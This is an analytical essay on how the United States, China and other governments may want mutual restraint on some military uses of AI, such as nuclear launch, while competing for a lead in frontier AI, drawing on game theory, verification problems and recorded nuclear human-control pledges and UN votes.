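# How government preferences for AI restraint vary by issue

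## What it means to want limits on one use of AI and a lead in another

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He added that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

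The general claim behind these remarks is that governments judge the possible results of AI competition issue by issue. A government may want mutual restraint on some uses of AI, with both it and its rival holding back, and also want a unilateral lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. If this is right, Bessent did not contradict himself. A more sceptical reading is that governments always want to compete, and talk of restraint only where they would give up nothing by it. The difference matters to negotiators, who can win real concessions one issue at a time if the first reading is right, but may otherwise be getting both sides to renounce things that neither meant to do anyway.

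### Who has argued it

The idea that a government's willingness to cooperate varies by issue predates the AI race. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) asked why states with no authority above them cooperate in some cases and not in others, and argued that this depends partly on how each government values the possible outcomes in each case. On this account, two states can disagree over tariffs and agree on arms without either being inconsistent.

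People were making this argument about AI by early 2024. Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) cites a Brookings paper in which Graham Webster and Ryan Hass called for shared boundaries on military automation. It also quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who said the two governments may deploy malware against each other but neither wants "random people on the street doing it". In May of that year, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks devoted to AI risks, which produced little. Afterwards, Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* argued that the subject was too broad for one treaty and recommended "multiple, targeted bargains". *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) turned this into advice for Washington, recommending a "dual-track strategy" of competing for the lead while working with Beijing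 against catastrophes that would hit both countries.

Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, pursued both a lead in AI and limits on its use. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that he worked hard to keep the American lead. He also defends the joint statement of November 2024, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as a sign that the two powers can manage risks while they compete. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian (2026) of Peking University calls the contest for military AI advantage "a classic zero-sum dynamic" but sees a basis for cooperation at the strategic level, where both governments have reason to fear that AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that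 when Bessent was asked how the United States could limit military AI together with China and also win the race, he answered that the issue had "two very different" components.

Not everyone accepts the division between limiting narrow uses of AI and competing at the frontier. According to Project Syndicate, the Chinese side in Geneva resisted American efforts to discuss AI risks separately from export controls on chips, and many Chinese experts suspected a ploy to keep China in second place. A government that thinks this way would see even a narrow safety agreement as part of the competition. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, would be so dangerous that both powers should prefer mutual restraint at the frontier as well. If governments came to believe that, their preferences on narrow uses and on the frontier would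 differ much less.

### Four outcomes and what it is to rank them

Take one issue and two rivals, and suppose that each can either hold back or go ahead. From the point of view of one government there are four outcomes:

- **Both hold back.** This is mutual restraint.
- **I lead.** I go ahead and my rival holds back.
- **Both go ahead.** Neither accepts a limit.
- **I fall behind.** I hold back and my rival goes ahead.

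*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, describes four possible outcomes for two states developing autonomous weapons. If both sign and enforce a verifiable limit, they keep rough military parity and run less risk of accidental escalation. If one accelerates alone, it gains a decisive edge in the air. If both accelerate, they pay for an arms race and risk misfires. If one keeps to the limit while the other cheats, the cheater's swarms outmatch the other's piloted aircraft. The scenario ranks leading as the best outcome for a state and falling behind as the worst. Because the scenario is invented, it isn't evidence of what any real army wants, and a general who thought such weapons unreliable might well rank the outcomes differently.

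A government's preference ranking on an issue is its ordering of the possible outcomes from best to worst. The ranking need not show how much better one outcome is than the next. As Oye notes, only the order matters when the rivals meet just once. Two comparisons in the ranking matter most. There is nothing to negotiate unless the government prefers both sides holding back to both going ahead. If it would rather lead than have both hold back, it has a motive to cheat on any deal it signs.

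### Four patterns of ranking

Game theorists have names for the common orders. The table gives a typical version of each.

| Pattern | Ranking, best to worst | What mutual restraint needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | I lead; both hold back; both go ahead; I fall behind | Enforcement |
| Assurance game | Both hold back; I lead; both go ahead; I fall behind | Trust that the rival will hold back too |
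| Deadlock | I lead; both go ahead; both hold back; I fall behind | Nothing will produce it, because the government does not want it |
| Harmony | Both hold back; I fall behind; I lead; both go ahead | No agreement at all |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. So both go ahead, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help much, since each side would gain by breaking it. They need a way to detect and punish cheating, or at least enough future dealings with each other that cheating now would hurt them later.

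In the assurance game, which Oye calls Stag Hunt, hunters have surrounded a stag. If they all stay in place, they all eat well. If one hunter doubts that the others will stay, he chases a passing rabbit and the stag escapes. No hunter wants to cheat for gain. Similarly, a government with this ranking of outcomes goes ahead only because it expects its rival to, so evidence that the rival is holding back can be enough to stop it.

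Deadlock is simpler. Oye points out that if Washington and Moscow both preferred an arms race to arms control, conflict would be inevitable. One government with that preference is enough to rule out a deal, however much the other wants one.

In Harmony, a government ranks "I fall behind" so high because it thinks going ahead would hurt it. The phrase is slightly misleading, since the government would hold back even if its rival did not and would not count this as a loss. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane distinguishes harmony from cooperation because in harmony each state's self-interested policy already serves the other's goals, without any bargaining. The United States came close to this in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that block unauthorised nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical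 Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a case of a leader giving technology away because doing so served its own interests.

One technology can fall under more than one pattern. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, because a state with the bomb can extract concessions from one without it. It models using them as an assurance game, provided that each side can retaliate and that a first strike would weaken the other side's retaliation. Two states might therefore race to build warheads while both prefer that nobody fires one.

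### Limits on a use and limits on a capability

AI allows a similar separation. A limit on a use forbids one way of employing AI and leaves the models alone. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is an example: a person must decide whether to launch, however clever the software on either side. A limit on a capability restricts how powerful a model may be. The ban on artificial superintelligence that US Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded in November 2026, reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, would be one. (The vocabulary invites confusion. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so an official promise about SI need not concern systems beyond human ability.)

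The country that leads in AI can agree to keep a human in charge of nuclear launch without giving up any of its lead in models, whereas a cap on models freezes that lead or lets the rival catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and expects both signatories' incentives to depend heavily on the size of that gap. Their incentives under a rule about who may order a nuclear launch do not obviously depend on it.

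This is probably the best intuitive reason to expect preferences to differ by issue, but the two kinds of limit are hard to separate. Sullivan observes that the same model can advance science and help carry out lethal attacks. Brundage and Werner, who want competition on one track and cooperation on the other, concede that the two are "deeply intertwined". Even joint safety research can speed up the race. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which emerged from safety work and also made models perform better. Jointly testing whether a model can help make weapons may also expose secrets to the partner. A government could therefore favour a narrow limit in principle and still refuse the cooperation needed to carry it out.

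### The issues and the forums

Four issues allow a comparison between the United States and China, with Russia and the other nuclear powers alongside.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. The main questions are how much AI these systems may use and whether a person must always make the final decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. States disagree about what counts as human control of these weapons, and by limiting them they would be restricting a technology that may win battles.

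Biological misuse means using AI to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Much of the worry is about terrorists and other private actors, which changes the politics, because neither government gains when they get such help. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that both powers have an interest in keeping advanced models from "malign nonstate actors" who would build biological or cyber weapons. A limit on biological misuse targets a use, but it has to work partly through the model, for instance by making it refuse certain requests. Frontier capability, the fourth issue, is the contest over who has the strongest models, so any limit would restrict the lead itself.

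Two UN forums matter for autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed these weapons for over a decade, and they decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a result. The First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, votes on resolutions before the full Assembly does. A government that opposes a proposal can stay silent in the CCW if another government objects, but a recorded vote in the First Committee shows its position.

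### Why a stated position is weak evidence

Nobody can observe a preference ranking directly, and official statements are a poor substitute. In September 2026, Bessent warned that if China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). His warning implies that falling behind is the worst outcome. But that is true in the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and deadlock alike, so we cannot tell from the remark whether Washington would accept mutual restraint at the frontier if China offered it credibly. The same article suggests that he was speaking partly to Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

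The American and Chinese governments also want the rest of the world to see them in dialogue, according to Project Syndicate, which accuses both of paying lip service to dialogue. According to Qi, American military leaders have signalled restraint and China has repeatedly denied seeking an AI arms race, but neither country is willing to look weak in military AI.

It can also be unclear whose views count as the government's. The Straits Times mentions differences between Bessent and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. Even one official's position can be unclear. Frudd reports that Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", while VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". VOA also notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on military decisions.

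Oye relays the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that observers should first suspect harmony when states cooperate and deadlock when they conflict. The 2024 nuclear statement may be a case of harmony. Sullivan says it would be hard to find a reasonable person in favour of handing nuclear weapons to AI, so the two presidents may have promised only what each would have done anyway. The statement took more than a year to negotiate, but that does not prove the parties wanted different things, since Sullivan attributes the delay to Chinese scepticism about American proposals and Russian opposition to similar language.

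Votes, budgets and weapons programmes are better evidence of what a government wants than remarks to a reporter, because they require it to give something up. They are still not conclusive, because a government that would gladly accept mutual restraint will build a weapon if it expects its rival to build one, and outsiders may then be unable to distinguish it from a government that never wanted restraint.

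## Why the same government can rank outcomes differently on different issues

Governments seldom write their rankings down, but a British army officer came close in a 1903 memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that if Britain alone built a line to Seistan, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money, but he thought this much better than letting Russia build alone. He therefore favoured building. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the officer never mentioned the possibility of neither country building, and that this omission strongly biased his analysis.

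The officer's ranking depended on details of the railway, such as its cost, which army it helped and whether a second line would neutralise the first. On another issue the same man, with the same distrust of Russia, might have ranked the outcomes differently. In the 1980s several scholars tried to develop this idea into a general account of cooperation between states. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, asked why states regulate some issues extensively and others hardly at all. He suggested that the reason could be that economic and security affairs typically involve different forms of strategic interaction, including what each side expects of the other.

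### What a government risks by holding back

Jervis starts from the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended. Two states that want only to keep what they have may therefore end up arming against each other.

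According to Jervis, states facing the dilemma are more likely to show restraint when mutual restraint brings large gains, when open competition is harmful, and when they can gain little by exploiting a rival that holds back. Restraint is also more likely when a state that holds back would lose little if its rival cheated, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. All of these conditions can differ between issues even when the government and its rival are the same.

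Jervis gives most weight to the loss from being cheated. A state that can absorb that loss can wait to see what its rival does, but a state that a surprise could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, both sides were considering the same rival and the same technology, and they disagreed mainly about how bad it would be to come second. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead in the weapon. Its advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets built it first.

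Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Jervis adds that arms become harder to give up when a military-industrial complex wants them for its own reasons, and easier when domestic problems compete for the money. By that reasoning, a government would find restraint harder on issues where a large domestic industry wants the technology built.

The prospect of a ruinous race does not always lead to restraint. If the worst outcome for each side is that both go ahead, worse even than falling behind, the game becomes what theorists call Chicken. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will never back down, because a rival that believes this has to yield to avoid the worst outcome.

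### Common interests and common aversions

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, distinguishes two reasons why states might stop deciding everything alone. One is a "dilemma of common interests", in which independent decisions produce an outcome that everyone likes less than another available outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In the 1930s, each country could improve its own position by raising trade barriers, but when all of them did, trade collapsed and every country's income fell. Agreements on such issues therefore need enforcement.

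In a "dilemma of common aversions", the parties all want to avoid a particular outcome, but they may not care how they avoid it, or may disagree about how. Drivers, for example, do not mind which side of the road they use as long as everyone uses the same one, and nobody gains by breaking that convention. A rule about how to tell a rival that a military AI system has malfunctioned might work this way, if both governments mainly fear a misunderstanding. A ban on a weapon that wins battles would not, because a government could gain by breaking it.

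Stein also describes a case in which one state gets its favourite outcome when everybody acts alone, while the other is unhappy with the result. The satisfied state has no reason to negotiate, and the unhappy one only makes things worse for itself by holding back alone. So Beijing's ranking of the outcomes on an issue matters as well as Washington's. The two may differ, and no agreement will form unless both governments prefer it to acting alone.

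### A small model

A simple model can put these ideas together. Its numbers are invented, and they only illustrate how a ranking depends on the stakes. Five quantities describe an issue from the point of view of one government:

- **B** is the benefit of going ahead, which the government keeps even if its rival does the same.
- **A** is the extra edge from being the only one to go ahead.
- **r** is the danger if one side goes ahead.
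- **R** is the danger if both do.
- **L** is the loss from being behind.

The four outcomes then have these values:

- Both hold back: 0
- I lead: B + A − r
- Both go ahead: B − R
- I fall behind: −L − r

The danger r counts against the government that falls behind because an accident or escalation that its rival causes can hurt it too.

A government prefers mutual restraint to a unilateral lead when 0 > B + A − r, or **r > A + B**. The danger of going ahead alone has to exceed everything the government would gain by it, including the edge. It prefers mutual restraint to open competition when 0 > B − R, or **R > B**. The edge doesn't appear in the second comparison because neither side has one when both go ahead.

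L appears in neither condition, which is why Bessent's warning about China pulling away did not settle whether Washington wants mutual restraint. L matters when a government decides what to do if its rival goes ahead anyway. It will then hold back only if −L − r is greater than B − R, which means that the extra danger it would create by joining in (R − r) must exceed the benefit of joining in plus the loss from staying behind (B + L).

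| Issue | (B, A, r, R, L) | Both hold back | I lead | Both go ahead | I fall behind | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated nuclear launch | (0, 1, 5, 8, 1) | 0 | −4 | −8 | −6 | Harmony |
| Autonomous weapons | (1, 4, 2, 4, 5) | 0 | 3 | −3 | −7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Frontier AI | (8, 10, 6, 6, 10) | 0 | 12 | 2 | −16 | Deadlock |
| Frontier AI, greater danger | (8, 10, 20, 20, 10) | 0 | −2 | −12 | −30 | Assurance game |

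**Automated nuclear launch.** B is 0, assuming that a government whose weapons would survive an attack gains nothing by letting software fire them. R is larger than r because two automated systems could set each other off. The government does better by holding back, whether its rival holds back (0 against −4) or automates (−6 against −8), so the pattern is harmony. Leading ranks above falling behind, the reverse of the usual order, because both countries bear the danger. If only the side that automated bore it, falling behind would score −1 instead of −6 and rank second.

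This result depends on the values assumed for A and B. A government that expected a first strike to kill its leaders before they could order retaliation might put B at 5. Mutual restraint would still be worth 0, but leading would now be worth 1, both going ahead −3 and falling behind −6. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. If B stayed at 0 and the edge A rose from 1 to 6, the game would be Chicken, and each side would want to automate first. The nuclear powers may therefore rank the outcomes differently even on the issue where agreement seems easiest.

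**Autonomous weapons.** B is only 1 because two armies with similar weapons mostly cancel out each other's advantage. A government would still benefit from cheating, since an army that alone has these weapons gains an advantage. If r rose above 5, the government would no longer benefit from cheating.

B is much larger for frontier AI because a country keeps most of the benefit of better medicines and more productive firms even if its rival's models are just as good. Limiting the models would mean giving up all of these benefits at once.

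In the last row, only the government's view of the danger changes. If the danger is the same whether one side or both go ahead, and the other numbers for frontier AI stay as they are, a government that puts the danger below 8 is in deadlock. Between 8 and 18 it faces a prisoner's dilemma, and above 18 an assurance game. Two officials could agree about the economics, the military edge and how bad losing would be, and still disagree about whether a treaty would be pointless or desirable, because one of them thinks the technology is more dangerous.

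Fear alone never gets this government to harmony, because joining the race adds no danger once the rival has started it. The government will therefore go ahead if it expects the rival to. With the numbers in the last row, it does better on average by holding back only if it thinks the rival is more than 90 per cent likely to do the same. If L were 0 instead of 10, that threshold would fall to 80 per cent, which fits Jervis's point about vulnerability, that a government needs less trust when it has less to lose by being cheated. Both percentages depend on how far apart the outcomes are, not just on their order.

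Washington and Beijing may also disagree about how great the danger is. If one put it at 6 and the other at 20, the more worried government would want a treaty and the other would not, so both would go ahead. That outcome would be worth −12 to the more worried government, far worse than mutual restraint but still better than holding back alone.

### Biological misuse

The model does not fit biological misuse, because the danger comes from third parties and neither government has an advantage to gain. Terrorists can look for whichever capable AI model refuses the least, so the weakest safeguard determines everyone's risk.

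Suppose, again with invented numbers, that protecting its own country's models lowers a government's payoff by 1, and that a capable model without safeguards anywhere in the world lowers every country's payoff by 10. If both governments protect their models, each loses 1. If neither does, each loses 10. If only one does, it loses 11 and the other loses 10. A government that stopped protecting its models while its rival continued would go from −1 to −10, so it has no incentive to cheat. Its only worry is losing 1 on safeguards that someone else's carelessness makes useless.

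A company in a third country that is not a party to the deal could release an equally capable model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. The United States and China would then lose 11 each despite keeping their promises. So even if both governments readily want an agreement on biological misuse, it could achieve little. By the same logic, the more careful government has a reason to share its safeguards with its rival, much as the United States once shared designs for locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union.

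The weakest-safeguard rule is an extreme assumption. Some would-be attackers won't find the laxest AI model or know how to use it, so even one country's safeguards probably do some good. The rule also applies only to private misuse. If a government wanted AI to help build its own biological weapons, whether AI gave it an edge would matter again, and the first model would apply.

### Bargaining over what to limit

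Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to giving each issue its own game with two choices per state, as Oye and his fellow contributors had done. Scholars who tried this had no theory for determining the states' preferences. They ended up arguing about how to assign preferences and what counted as cooperating, and their explanations depended mostly on these assumptions. The same objection applies to the invented numbers above, since a different r can produce a different pattern.

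In Fearon's view, on nearly all issues states first bargain over which deal to make and then have to enforce it. "Holding back" can always mean more than one possible deal. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons could cover every weapon that picks its own targets or only those that attack people, and each government will prefer the version that exempts its own weapons.

Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition between two states, each holding out for the deal it prefers. Delay hurts both states because neither gets the benefits of a deal in the meantime. The expected delay depends on how much the two deals differ, how much the lack of a deal hurts, and how heavily the states discount the future. Suppose possible deals lie on a scale from 0 to 1, the two on offer are at 0.4 and 0.6, and each state loses 0.5 a year without a deal. If the states discount the future at 10 per cent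 a year and do not settle at once, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of about 13 months. At 2 per cent, it gives about five and a half years.

Fearon agrees with earlier theorists that a deal is easier to enforce when states care about the future, because they have more to lose by cheating. Those theorists concluded that such states cooperate more easily, but Fearon argues that caring about the future also makes the terms more worth fighting over, since the parties will have to live with them for longer. A long negotiation over the definition of an autonomous weapon could therefore mean that the governments take the prospect of a treaty seriously.

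States may sign an agreement quickly because they expect that nobody could enforce any deal. Fearon notes that they then have no reason to bargain seriously, and one of them may concede the terms at any time without intending to keep to them. States can also sign easily under harmony, where each prefers restraint whatever the others do, which is why sceptics read little into such agreements.

Fearon's objection is stronger against the labels than against the idea that the stakes differ. He grants that bargaining and enforcement do not arise in the same way on every issue, and his own model includes both the gain from cheating and the loss from having no deal. But he does show that two governments may both prefer mutual restraint and still fail to agree because they cannot settle what to restrain.

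The small model also treats a lead as something a government either has or lacks, whereas *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* ties the signatories' incentives to the size of the gap between them. It assumes each government is a single decision-maker with one rival. It also treats every issue separately, although a government may fear that a concession on weapons will weaken its position in frontier AI.

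### Checking and breaking out

A government may want mutual restraint but reject it because it could not tell whether its rival was complying. Verification, the means of checking compliance, changes which of the four outcomes a government can expect to get, but not how much it likes each one.

Fearon gives a condition for a deal to hold when each side would respond to cheating by abandoning restraint for good:

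discount rate × detection lag ≤ ln [(gain from cheating + cost of open competition) ÷ (gain from cheating − value of mutual restraint)]

The detection lag is the time a state can cheat before its rival notices and reacts. If the table's values for autonomous weapons are yearly amounts, cheating is worth 3, mutual restraint 0 and open competition −3, so the right-hand side is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A government that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would keep the deal if its rival could catch it cheating within about seven years. A government that discounts at 70 per cent because it expects a war soon would keep the deal only if its rival could catch it within about a year.

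Nuclear arms control had an advantage because inspectors could take physical measurements. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so experts built equipment that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable method for AI. Researchers studying the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits.

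Checking compliance is hard when inspectors can't tell a forbidden activity from a permitted one, or when they might learn too many other secrets while looking. Battleships posed neither problem in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty limited them without any inspections. Their guns and armour set them apart from merchant ships, and intelligence services could watch the shipyards. Civilian nuclear plants look much like the early stages of a weapons programme, but they are separate from a country's armed forces, so governments could let inspectors in without exposing much else.

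Anti-satellite weapons could be hard to distinguish from civilian spacecraft, because a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite for repairs could also sabotage it. American officials also feared that inspections would expose both military secrets and civilian uses of space. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to negotiate limits on these weapons, and failed each time.

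General-purpose AI looks more like the satellites than the battleships, since the same model has civilian and military uses and a close inspection could reveal a lot about the firm or army that uses it. Nuclear launch systems are less entangled with the rest of the economy, but no government is likely to let a rival examine them. If the pattern for launch systems really is harmony, the lack of inspection hardly matters, because neither side would want to cheat. It matters a lot for autonomous weapons, because each side would gain by cheating and a drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that does not.

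Limits also differ in how easily a government can break out of them, meaning go from complying to having a useful amount of what they forbid. A navy that starts building illegal battleships needs years to finish them, so its rivals have time to respond even if they are slow to notice. An army that already has thousands of drones may need only new software to remove the human operator, and it could install this on the eve of a war. In that case, even perfect peacetime inspections would give little warning.

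Fast breakout also undermines Fearon's condition, which assumes that a cheater's gains stop once its rival reacts. If a few weeks of cheating could win a war or secure a lasting lead, the rival would react too late to deter it. Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can watch the other's behaviour and never loses much from a single betrayal. This approach would work better for gradually reducing the number of drones than for a promise about their software, because an army could break that promise on all its drones at once.

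## Human control over nuclear weapons

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), have each promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. It also lists similar statements from India and Pakistan. Nuclear launch is therefore the strongest candidate for an issue on which rivals in AI want the same limit, although a promise about software is no easier to check inside a nuclear command system than on a drone. The governments' wording differs, mainly in how much of the process before a launch order a person has to control.

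### Where AI can enter

NC3 includes the systems that warn of an attack, help leaders choose a response, and carry launch orders. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) uses "AI" in these systems to mean software trained on large amounts of data, rather than older software that follows rules written in advance.

AI could be used at several stages of nuclear command and control. In early warning, satellites detect the heat of a rocket and radars track its flight, and a trained model could judge whether a signal comes from a missile, a space launch or sunlight reflected off a cloud. In data fusion, a model could combine those signals with intelligence reports into a single picture of what the rival is doing. Decision-support software could then estimate how many minutes remain to act, propose targets and predict how the rival would respond. Finally, a machine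 could transmit the launch order or fire the weapons without human approval.

Governments often describe their policy as keeping a human "in the loop". In 2012 the US Department of Defense defined the phrase, for weapons in general, to mean that a person has to select the targets and authorise the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop the machine but doesn't have to approve what it does. Under the 2012 definition, a president who receives a machine's warning and picks from a machine's list of options is in the loop. The president makes the final choice, but software has determined what the president knows and which options are available.

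People at earlier steps have mattered too. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a handful of incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought it odd that the Americans would start a war with so few missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the attack. If a model had already merged the satellite and radar data into one confident assessment, an officer in his place might have had no independent data to check it against.

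The earlier steps can matter a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 10 million, about 99 alarms in 100 are false. In a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that day at one in 1,000, and the same alarm would then seem about 99 per cent likely to be real. An AI system that wrongly reported that a rival was preparing to strike could therefore do as much harm as one that misread a radar signal, because it would change how leaders interpreted the next alarm.

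In reality, nobody could be confident of the false-alarm rate. Mennesson and Harjani point out that little data exists for training or testing AI for nuclear operations, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data to make the system ignore certain threats, and this might not be discovered until a crisis. Operators under pressure may trust the output too much because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion.

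### What the nuclear powers have promised

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording is from the White House account of the meeting, and the official Chinese account matched it. In both accounts, they also called for prudence in developing military AI. Neither account defined human control or mentioned what AI may do before that decision is made.

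The United States, Britain and France had made a broader pledge more than two years earlier, in a joint paper for the NPT review conference of August 2022. They promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. Because it covers "informing" decisions, the pledge extends to early warning and decision support, but each government can decide which actions are "critical". Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 had promised human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves open the possibility of using AI in those systems.

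All three governments wanted others to join them. Before Lima, the State Department official Paul Dean said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia (The News International, *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*). The United States had also included the pledge in the first draft of its 2023 declaration on military AI, but not in the final version. In September 2024, a conference on military AI in Seoul adopted a document with the broader wording. Sixty countries supported it, but of the five recognised nuclear powers only the United States, Britain and France did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025).

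China therefore did not endorse the broader Seoul pledge in September but accepted the narrower Lima one in November. The Seoul document covered much more than nuclear weapons, so China may have had reasons unrelated to them. Still, the Lima sentence does not limit China's use of AI in early warning and planning.

The table gives the main commitments that the Arms Control Association lists.

| Government | Where it made the commitment | What people are to control |
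|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the NPT review conference, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision |
| China | Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Report to the NPT review conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field, under strict oversight by the country's leaders |
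| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems". The phrase sounds broader than the Lima sentence but is not specifically about nuclear weapons. In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

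US policy on human control of nuclear weapons has survived a change of president. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised the same "in all cases". In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as US policy that AI should not weaken the rule that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. This rule covers what happens after the president decides and does not settle how much AI may do beforehand.

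The 2026 review conference could have turned these national promises into a common one, but it ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. The statements on human control in the American, Russian and French reports to the conference therefore remained national policy. In July, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definition or limit for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. The five recognised nuclear powers have sponsored a dialogue on nuclear risks between experts and young scholars since 2009, but the Future of Life Institute says the dialogue does not cover AI.

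### Resolution 80/23

In 2025, Mexico turned to the UN, where it proposed the text that became General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The preamble cites the Lima statement, urges other governments to make similar ones, and quotes the pledge by Britain and France. The resolution demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, people keep control and oversight of their command, control and communications systems, whether or not those systems use AI. It urges nuclear powers that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm and implement this principle and rule out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

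The demand goes further than the Lima statement because it covers all the systems that lead up to the decision. The request for information is much milder, since governments would tell other states about their safeguards voluntarily and only as far as national security allowed. When Mexico introduced the draft on 30 October 2025, it told the First Committee that the resolution would cost nothing and set up no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

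The committee adopted the draft the next day by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly passed it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained in the Assembly, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

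France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), made on behalf of the United States, Britain and France, objected in a single sentence that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The next sentence repeated the three countries' promise of human control. Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it quoted their policy with approval.

Russia called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "AI" or "human control" meant, so they could interpret any promise in conflicting ways. It also thought separating AI in nuclear systems from the wider balance between the nuclear powers was counterproductive, and it wanted those powers to lead the discussion.

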